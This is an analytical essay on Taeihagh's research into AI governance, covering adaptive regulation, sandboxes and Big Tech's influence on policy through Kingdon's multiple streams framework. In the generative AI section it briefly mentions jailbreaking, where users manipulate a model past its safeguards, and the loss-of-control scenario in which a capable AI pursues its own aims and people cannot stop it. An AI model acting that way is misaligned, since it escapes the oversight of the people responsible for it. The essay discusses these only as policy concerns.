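In *Assessing the regulatory challenges of emerging disruptive technologies*, Taeihagh, Ramesh and Howlett (2021) asked how governments should respond to technologies whose direction is still unclear, and whether any general principles apply. Regulators who act early don't yet know what to forbid, but if they wait, companies and customers may already depend on the technology. In *Governance of artificial intelligence*, Taeihagh draws on this work to point out that technology can spread faster than regulators can respond, and that companies know much more about it than regulators do.

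The second point helps explain the vague laws criticized in the 2021 article. Officials who do not understand a system well enough to write specific duties write general ones. Lawmakers may also keep laws vague so that programmers can experiment, and programmers can later use that vagueness to avoid responsibility for the results. Machine learning makes the problem worse. The system derives its rules from data, and a slight change in the input can produce a very different output, so the manufacturer may not have been able to foresee a harmful decision. Laws that treat machines as tools under human control do not fit such cases well.

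Voluntary standards and codes of conduct are easier to update than statutes, and governments and industry had adopted many by 2021. Taeihagh doubts they are enough. Companies can ignore them, and guidelines from different bodies may conflict. Large technology companies also help write them, and regulators who need the companies' expertise may come to serve the companies' interests, a problem called regulatory capture.

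### From narrow to generative AI

The 2021 article introduced a special issue of the journal *Policy and Society*. Its list of risks includes safety, liability, privacy and employment, like the list for vehicles, and adds discrimination and the loss of human autonomy. Some of the material comes directly from two articles by Lim and Taeihagh on self-driving vehicles in smart cities, which use data and connected devices to run services. One covered privacy and cybersecurity, including the possibility that agencies would track passengers' movements. The other examined how the vehicles make decisions, including the problem of "corner cases", unusual situations that the system's training did not cover.

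Taeihagh limited the 2021 article to narrow AI, meaning systems for restricted tasks such as chess or speech recognition. He reported a broad consensus among researchers that AI fell short of human cognitive abilities. This view, common at the time, made it natural to discuss AI one application at a time. The article is now a record of the period before ChatGPT's public release in late 2022, which gave people a single system for a very wide range of tasks. No single ministry could easily claim responsibility for such a system.

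Taeihagh's *Governance of Generative AI* (2025) introduced a second special issue of the same journal. It still lists opacity, bias and privacy among the risks. The new risks include hallucination, in which a system produces false information, and jailbreaking, in which a user manipulates a model into giving answers that its safeguards should block. Models can also leak sensitive information. New problems for governments include copyright, fraud and realistic fake media. In 2021 Taeihagh cited research that put scientific and engineering jobs requiring "creative intelligence" at lower risk of automation, but his concerns about work in the 2025 article include the creative industries, according to *A framework for governance of Generative AI* (2025), a summary for public managers from the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG).

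The proposed remedies changed less than the risks did. In 2021 Taeihagh discussed adaptive governance, in which governments revise rules as they learn more, and hybrid governance, which combines industry standards with public oversight. He also considered writing legal rules into the systems themselves, such as making a robot automatically blur the faces it films, though many laws depend on exceptions and judgements that are hard to code. The 2025 article recommends governance that is adaptive, participatory and proactive. ANZSOG lists more training and capacity in the public sector, pilot programmes and, again, sandboxes.

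A sandbox is harder to design for generative AI than for cars. Singapore could restrict experimental vehicles to approved roads and add more difficult roads later, but a model that millions of people already use online cannot be confined this way. A regulator can still use a sandbox to test how a bank or hospital applies the model, but that does not limit the model's use elsewhere during the test.

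The 2025 article also lists "control challenges". As ANZSOG explains it, generative systems operate with different degrees of autonomy, so regaining control during a malfunction is harder with some than with others. This is a more modest concern than the loss of control that many AI safety researchers fear, in which a capable system that works well pursues its own aims and people cannot stop it. Catastrophic risk is not among the headings in the article's abstract, which does mention a contribution to the special issue that draws on AI safety research to propose new regulation. The 2021 article came closer to the subject in its discussion of autonomous weapons, where Taeihagh reported fears that machines beyond human control could inflict casualties and escalate crises on a much larger scale.

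### Does adaptive governance work?

Adaptive governance has become the central recommendation in this work, but its meaning has shifted. In 2018 Taeihagh and Lim classified Singapore's vehicle sandbox as control, and used "adaptation" only for cases such as Australia's consultation on four possible ways to regulate safety. By 2025 the same sandbox had become a leading example of adaptive governance. The later usage is defensible, since the 2021 article counts both sandboxes and regular risk assessments as adaptive. But it also covers almost any policy that a government revises, so it is difficult to say what would count as a failure.

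There is little evidence on the results of these policies. The vehicle study does not compare crashes or hacking incidents before and after a rule, or between countries with strict and lenient rules. The reported findings on Singapore are mostly about what the government did, how quickly it acted and what residents said they would use. They do not show that a sandbox made anyone safer. Taeihagh's classification could be a starting point for testing whether regulation improves safety if someone added accident and deployment figures for the same nine jurisdictions. The online experiment in the project on trust in AI comes closer to testing the effect of regulation, but it measures trust rather than safety.

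Reuel and Undheim, who support adaptive governance, warn in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) that it risks insufficient oversight, insufficient depth, regulatory uncertainty and regulatory capture. Taeihagh's work partly addresses some of these concerns. Singapore required safety assessments before road tests, so its flexible approach still included oversight. Publishing standards based on the lessons of a pilot should reduce uncertainty, although a company still cannot know how the next revision will affect a product it is designing now.

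Capture is harder to prevent, because an adaptive regulator needs a steady supply of information and the companies have most of it. Taeihagh recognised the danger in 2021 and, drawing on other scholars, called for continuing attention to the balance of power between public and private bodies. The Singapore cases suggest a more concrete step. The 2017 amendment gave the minister legal power to obtain trial data, so the government did not have to depend entirely on what developers chose to share. A similar power over AI companies would let officials check what the companies tell them, although the companies would still have more expertise.

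In *Governance fix?*, an article in the 2025 special issue, Ulnicane examines the work of the G7, the OECD and the AI Safety Summit on generative AI and finds their approach narrow and technocratic. The public has little part in governing the technology, despite using it widely. Ulnicane argues elsewhere that these efforts focus on risks and neglect the technology's purpose and place in society. Revising rules more often would not necessarily give the public a say in that purpose.

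Taeihagh accepts much of this. The 2025 introduction identifies limited public engagement as a problem and calls for wider participation. The studies of Singapore do not yet reflect that position. Their main evidence from the public is the acceptance survey, which measures whether people intend to use autonomous systems. It does not measure whether they would rather have the money spent on something else, such as more ordinary buses.

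## Big Tech's influence on policy, and what Taeihagh recommends

In 2021, Taeihagh warned that regulators who depend on technology companies for expertise may come to serve those companies. With Khanal and Zhang, he later asked how far large technology companies ("Big Tech") influence public policy, including policy on subjects other than technology. They used a theory of politics in which nobody is in charge of designing policy, unlike Taeihagh's thesis, in which a planner picks measures from a library.

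### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon developed the multiple streams framework to explain why governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. It describes three streams of activity that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people argue about which conditions deserve the government's attention. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions and ask whether they are feasible and acceptable. The politics stream covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Policy tends to change when the three streams briefly come together, in what Kingdon called a policy window. A focusing event, such as a disaster, can help open one.

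Suppose a city engineer has drawn up a plan to lower speed limits, but nobody wants it. Then a driver kills a child outside a school, and voters elect a mayor who promised safer streets. There is now a problem the plan could solve and a politician who might back it, but somebody still has to connect them, perhaps a campaigner who has promoted the plan for years. Kingdon called such a person a policy entrepreneur. According to Integration and Implementation Insights (2017), a research blog, policy entrepreneurs invest time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in the hope of a later return, and they often promote ideas that are new to the place. They can rarely get a policy adopted alone, so much of their skill lies in timing.

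### Generative AI and the technology stream

The first article by Khanal and colleagues appeared online in 2024 and in print in 2025. It treats the release of ChatGPT as a focusing event that helped large technology companies gain power faster. These companies already owned digital platforms with strong network effects, meaning that each service becomes more useful as more people join it. The platforms brought in money, staff and data, which the companies could then use in every stream:

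| Stream | Usual participants | How the companies take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Academics, journalists | Hiring researchers, funding research, sponsoring journalism, running search engines and social media |
| **Policy** | Consultants, administrators | Owning digital infrastructure, supplying tools to governments |
| **Politics** | Parties, politicians, legislators | Lobbying, financing political actors, exchanging staff with government, hosting political debate |

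Kingdon's account depends on the streams being fairly separate. Khanal and colleagues argue that if the same few companies are active in all of them, the streams lose their independence and those companies gain power that governments will find hard to hold to account.

The article also adds a technology stream centred on Big Tech. In this version the companies mainly serve their own interests, whereas other scholars' technology stream centres on innovation. Innovation and self-interest are hard to separate in practice, because companies often innovate to make money. The distinction matters most when the two conflict, for instance if a company buys a promising rival and shuts it down.

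### Research, media, government tools and lobbying

The companies hire leading AI researchers and pay for a growing amount of academic work. Some experts fear "academic capture", in which industry money affects what scholars study or conclude. DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech Is Still Pulling the Strings in Politics*, a summary of the first article, describes a conflict of interest in which the companies both produce AI research and profit from it. Its example is Google's firing of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who had publicly raised concerns about new kinds of AI. (Google said she had resigned.) Her case is evidence about research inside a company, where the employer can dismiss the author.

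In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list company-funded doctorates and joint posts as forms of industry influence on universities. The joint posts let academics draw a technology company's salary while publishing under a university's name. They add that Big Tech sponsors major conferences on the harms of algorithms. They presented their own critical paper at one of these conferences, so sponsorship evidently does not prevent all criticism.

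The companies' influence on the media is partly indirect. News outlets compete for search rankings and clicks, which makes their coverage more alike, and many depend on the platforms for advertising or sponsorship. Generative AI extends this influence because companies that used to rank other people's content now also produce their own. DataEthics.eu also mentions Amazon's ownership of *The Washington Post*, but Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, bought the paper personally. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in *The New York Times* in which 67% of the quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society groups. That fits the claim that the companies help define the problem, although reporters would probably quote the makers of a new product heavily even if those makers owned no platforms.

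In the policy stream, a company that already owns the infrastructure can make a digital solution cheap to adopt. Faith in markets and technical expertise also makes such solutions easier for politicians to defend. *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report by Cecilia Rikap for the think tank Common Wealth, lists 153 active contracts between Microsoft and the US defence department in the 2025 fiscal year, worth over $1.5 billion in total. Amazon's cloud business had 80, worth over $573 million. Google had 11, worth $18 million, before it signed a much larger deal in July 2025.

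These are small sums for companies of this size. Microsoft's annual revenue is about $282 billion, and Google agreed to a temporary 71% discount on some services for the US government. Rikap infers that the companies' main motive is political, since a government that runs on their clouds will find it hard to regulate them. The discount alone is weak support for this, because companies in many industries cut prices to win customers who will find it hard to leave. But the dependence matters whatever the motive. The US Air Force's satellite control system runs on Amazon's cloud. *Infrastructural Capture*, an analysis by oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, says the US government increasingly carries out essential functions through a handful of private companies' systems.

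The clearest figures are for the politics stream. According to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), 11 Big Tech companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Sludge also cites the consumer group Public Citizen, which counted 78 lobbyists who named data centres in their filings in 2023 and 406 in 2025. Some of those lobbyists may work for power companies or builders. Lobbying figures also measure effort rather than influence, since a company may spend more because it is losing.

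### The super policy entrepreneur

In *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2026) gave the name "super policy entrepreneur" to an actor with this kind of reach. The term describes an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that researchers compare with real cases. A super policy entrepreneur is prominent in every stream and influences every stage of policymaking, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results. It also works across many policy subsystems, the communities of officials, experts and interest groups that form around a subject such as health or transport.

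The last feature is the main difference between the new term and older ones. A drug company may act in all three streams by funding research, proposing patent rules and lobbying legislators, but mostly within health. A cloud company can sell to hospitals, schools and the army in dozens of countries.

Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies come close to the ideal type and can change how policy windows open and who exploits them. A technology company can force governments to respond by releasing a product to millions of people, whereas the campaigner in the speed-limit example has to wait for a window. ChatGPT is an imperfect example because OpenAI was not yet one of the giants, although it relied on Microsoft's money and computers. The 2026 article also acknowledges that institutions and politics limit what the companies achieve. The abstract of the first article doesn't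 mention these limits and describes the companies' influence as "ubiquitous".

The word "entrepreneur" is debatable here. Policy entrepreneurs usually want to change something. A company that persuades a government to adopt AI in its offices fits that description well, but one that lobbies to keep rules weak is defending what it has and could just as well be called an interest group. Kingdon's entrepreneurs also matter because they achieve a lot with limited means, whereas Microsoft has large resources.

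### Are technology companies different from oil and drug companies?

Taeihagh told NUS that earlier actors had done some of these things, but that he and his co-authors had not seen it happen "to this degree before". His claim is about breadth and scale, but other writers also see a difference in kind. Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Money Machine* compares the companies with Big Oil and Big Pharma and concludes that they are more dangerous because they control the places where much public debate happens. Bot Populi's *Big Tech’s Unique Lobby Playbook* makes a similar point about Google, which used its own services to influence an ongoing political debate in Brazil.

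Much of the other evidence does not distinguish technology companies from those in other industries. Birhane and colleagues found that technology companies' tactics closely resemble those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. Fossil fuel companies also sit on university boards and pay for research. Drug companies lobby, hire former officials, and fund think tanks and patient groups. Companies in other industries also influence policy outside their own sector. According to Common Wealth, the drug company Pfizer, along with IBM and Microsoft, originally drafted TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, which applies to software, films and seeds in most of the world.

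The strongest argument for a new category is that these companies control platforms and the systems that governments run on. Even by that measure, "Big Tech" covers very different businesses. NUS names Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Alibaba as examples. Nvidia mainly sells chips and has no large social network or search engine. The Chinese government can discipline Alibaba far more easily than the US government can discipline Google. Perhaps only two or three companies come close to the ideal type.

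The claim that these companies approximate the ideal type can be tested, though an ideal type itself cannot be false. A fair test would score an oil company, a drug company and a technology company on the same grid of streams, stages and subsystems. If the oil company filled nearly as many cells as the technology company, the new term would add little. Another test would take every major technology bill in one country over ten years, including the bills the companies opposed, and count how often they got what they wanted. Many defeats would count against the claim, but if its defenders attributed every defeat to "institutional constraints", it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

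Focusing events could also hurt the companies. *In the metaverse, politicians can hear you scream*, a two-wave survey experiment in France, Germany, the UK and the US, examines whether corporate scandals increase public support for regulating the companies. If scandals regularly opened policy windows that the companies could not close, the companies would have less control over these windows than the 2026 article suggests.

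Illustrative cases can show that the companies are present at each point in the process, but they are weaker evidence that a policy would have been different without them, since many governments wanted AI for economic and military reasons anyway. Common Wealth comes closer to showing this by following one idea over time. A US commission on AI and national security, set up in 2018, recommended large public investment in AI. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2023 a task force that included current and former Google employees suggested giving researchers access to commercial clouds. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan adopted essentially that recommendation. This sequence suggests that the companies influenced policy, but it covers only one idea in one country, chosen because the companies benefited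 from it.

### Capture and "frenemies"

Birhane and colleagues treat much of the same influence as regulatory capture. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The researchers found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common justifications for resisting rules were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

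The numbers depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5% respectively. The experts had picked articles about capture, so the Reuters figures are the better guide, although private lobbying often goes unreported. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled the differences by discussion. The researchers say they did not measure whether any mechanism changed a regulation.

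Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common group of mechanisms in their study was "elusion of law", in which companies ignored existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition or labour, or read them in self-serving ways. A company that can disregard a law has less need to change it. This finding could still be useful to the multiple streams articles, because Kingdon's framework explains how policies come about, which makes it easy to miss the power companies have to disregard them.

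Common Wealth gives the government a larger role, calling the US government and the companies "frenemies" who strengthen each other and also fight over power. The government has threatened tariffs of 100% on countries that tax digital services, which helps the companies. It has also taken a 10% stake in Intel and demanded 25% of Nvidia's revenue from certain chip sales to China. Amazon agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement over claims that it had tricked customers into subscriptions. A court found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but did not break the company up. Common Wealth thinks the companies will probably gain the upper hand, because the government needs their clouds more than they need its contracts.

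That forecast is uncertain, but the examples are useful because they show that governments also act, rather than just absorbing the effects of what companies do. Rikap also wants governments to tax the companies and build a public alternative to their cloud services, and chooses evidence with that aim in mind.

### What Taeihagh recommends

In the NUS feature of August 2026, Taeihagh says he and his co-authors had expected more clashes between the companies and governments. As generative AI spread, they instead saw a move towards "symbiosis", in which governments routinely use the companies' tools to carry out policy. In his view, each advance strengthens the companies further, because they own or control most of the leading models.

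Taeihagh also said that AI-related capital spending drove roughly half of US economic growth, after inflation, in the first half of 2025. NUS gives no source for the figure. Such estimates vary a lot with the method, since much of the spending goes on imported chips and servers, which do not count towards a country's output. Even a smaller share would give a government a strong reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

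Taeihagh calls the debate about technology "technocratic" because it leaves decisions to a few technical experts. He wants wider public participation, partly so that societies are better prepared for scams, deepfakes and the erosion of local culture. He thinks public institutions can act and a public backlash can still stop a company, so he considers it important that people understand what is going on.

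Developing countries have the least bargaining power, since they can hardly do without the companies' services. Taeihagh recommends that countries outside the major powers cooperate regionally and negotiate as blocs. A company can walk away from one small market more easily than from ten at once. However, the EU's experience suggests that size is not enough. It is the largest such bloc, yet according to Common Wealth, pressure from trade talks with the US contributed to the European Commission's decision to delay enforcing the AI Act. A bloc of poorer countries would also have to stop its members from individually offering the companies better terms.

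Taeihagh proposes that the major powers reach a "minimum viable agreement" on the most dangerous uses of AI. He argues that the race between the United States and China makes each government reluctant to regulate its own companies for fear of falling behind. Common Wealth reports that the companies have repeatedly cited China as a reason for Western governments not to regulate them, including at a congressional hearing in 2020. A narrow agreement would let both governments accept a limit without giving up the wider competition. The feature does not specify which uses the agreement should cover or how each side would check that the other was complying.

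Neither the feature nor the abstracts of the two Big Tech articles include a view on whether AI could cause human extinction or on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Taeihagh may have views on both, but readers can't infer them from their absence in these texts.
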